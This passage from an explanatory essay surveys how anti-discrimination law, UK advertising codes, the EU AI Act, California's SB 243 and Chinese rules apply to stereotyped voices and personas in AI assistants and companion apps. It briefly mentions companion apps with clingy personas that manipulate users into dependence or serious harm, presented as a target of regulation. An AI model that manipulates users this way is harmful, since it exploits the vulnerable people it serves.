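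The trial court accepted this, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 1971. It held that an airline's essential business is to transport people safely, and that a pleasant atmosphere is secondary. An employer could exclude men only if hiring them would undermine the essence of the business. The judges thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' prejudices decide whether discrimination was lawful, since the Act was meant partly to overcome them.

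Southwest Airlines tried a more openly commercial version of the argument to defend its refusal to hire men as flight attendants or ticket agents. It said its brand image, built on "love" and female attendants in hot pants, was crucial to its financial success. In *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines* (1981), a federal court in Texas ruled that the airline sold transport and used sex appeal only to attract customers. In Southwest's own survey, passengers had ranked on-time departures above attentive hostesses.

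Amazon's and Microsoft's explanations for their assistants' voices closely resemble Pan Am's. But the rulings don't apply to the choice of voice, because the Act protects workers and job applicants, and Amazon doesn't turn down a male applicant by giving Alexa a woman's voice. A man whom a company refused to consider as the voice actor might have a better claim, but voice actors are often contractors, whom the Act generally doesn't cover. Federal guidelines also allow employers to choose an actor by sex when a role needs it for authenticity.

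Even if the law did apply to companion apps, the distinction in the *Wilson* case wouldn't restrict them much. The court accepted that sex can be a genuine job requirement where the service itself is sexual entertainment, and an AI girlfriend's service is closer to that than to a flight attendant's.

Accent conversion does involve employees, but the Act doesn't protect foreign citizens who work outside the United States. An Indian agent in Bangalore therefore couldn't use it to challenge a rule that made everyone convert their accent.

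Laws against discrimination by businesses protect customers in a similar way. They could apply if a chatbot gave Black users worse service. They fit Paradot's skin-tone pricing less well, because everyone who wanted a white character paid the higher price, whatever their own race.

### Rules on advertising and AI

The British advertising codes come closest to a direct rule against stereotypes. Since June 2019 they have banned advertisements from using gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence. The regulator upheld the first complaints under the rule that August. One was about a cream cheese advertisement in which two fathers were so distracted by food that they left their babies on a conveyor belt.

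The codes cover an app's advertisements, including marketing on its own website, but not the app itself. A company might have to withdraw an advertisement that showed a helpless AI girlfriend, but it could still sell the same character. The usual penalty is also mild, since the regulator's main power is to stop the advertisement from appearing again.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI products, but mostly for reasons other than stereotyping. Rauh and colleagues note that it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. They suggest the ban might cover some companion apps' tactics. A clingy persona could be illegal if it manipulated users into serious harm, but relying on a stereotype wouldn't be enough to make it illegal.

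With some exceptions, the Act bans systems that use biometric data, which can include a person's voice, to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation, but sex isn't one of the listed traits. The ban therefore wouldn't cover a voice assistant that inferred a caller's gender and gave women different advice, though this might break another rule, such as the EU's separate law on equal treatment of men and women as customers.

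Rauh and colleagues want the EU to classify AI services that encourage relationships as "high-risk", which would require companies to assess and reduce risks before selling the services. That could give regulators a way to ask about stereotypes, but the researchers' main concerns are safety and psychological harm.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must make clear that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest breaks every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, but legislators removed this. The law doesn't regulate stereotypes, and its definition of a companion excludes customer-service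 bots and ordinary smart speakers.

China has the broadest wording on discrimination. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination based on characteristics such as ethnicity, sex and age when they choose training data, design algorithms and offer services. The rules don't make clear whether a submissive female persona counts as discrimination if the app treats all its users alike.

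In its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, UNESCO asks governments to keep gender stereotyping out of AI systems, but the recommendation isn't binding. According to TechRadar, no clear regulatory standards yet address gender stereotyping in AI design.

China's newer rules, which took effect in July 2026, deal specifically with companion apps. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes measures to limit emotional dependence, ban minors from relationships with AI, and make companies warn a user's emergency contact in a mental health crisis. The article links these measures to the government's worry about falling birth rates. None of the measures it describes concerns stereotypes, but they could still change some stereotyped characters, because a company that has to discourage dependence now has a legal reason to make a character like Soul's bossy boyfriend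 less possessive.
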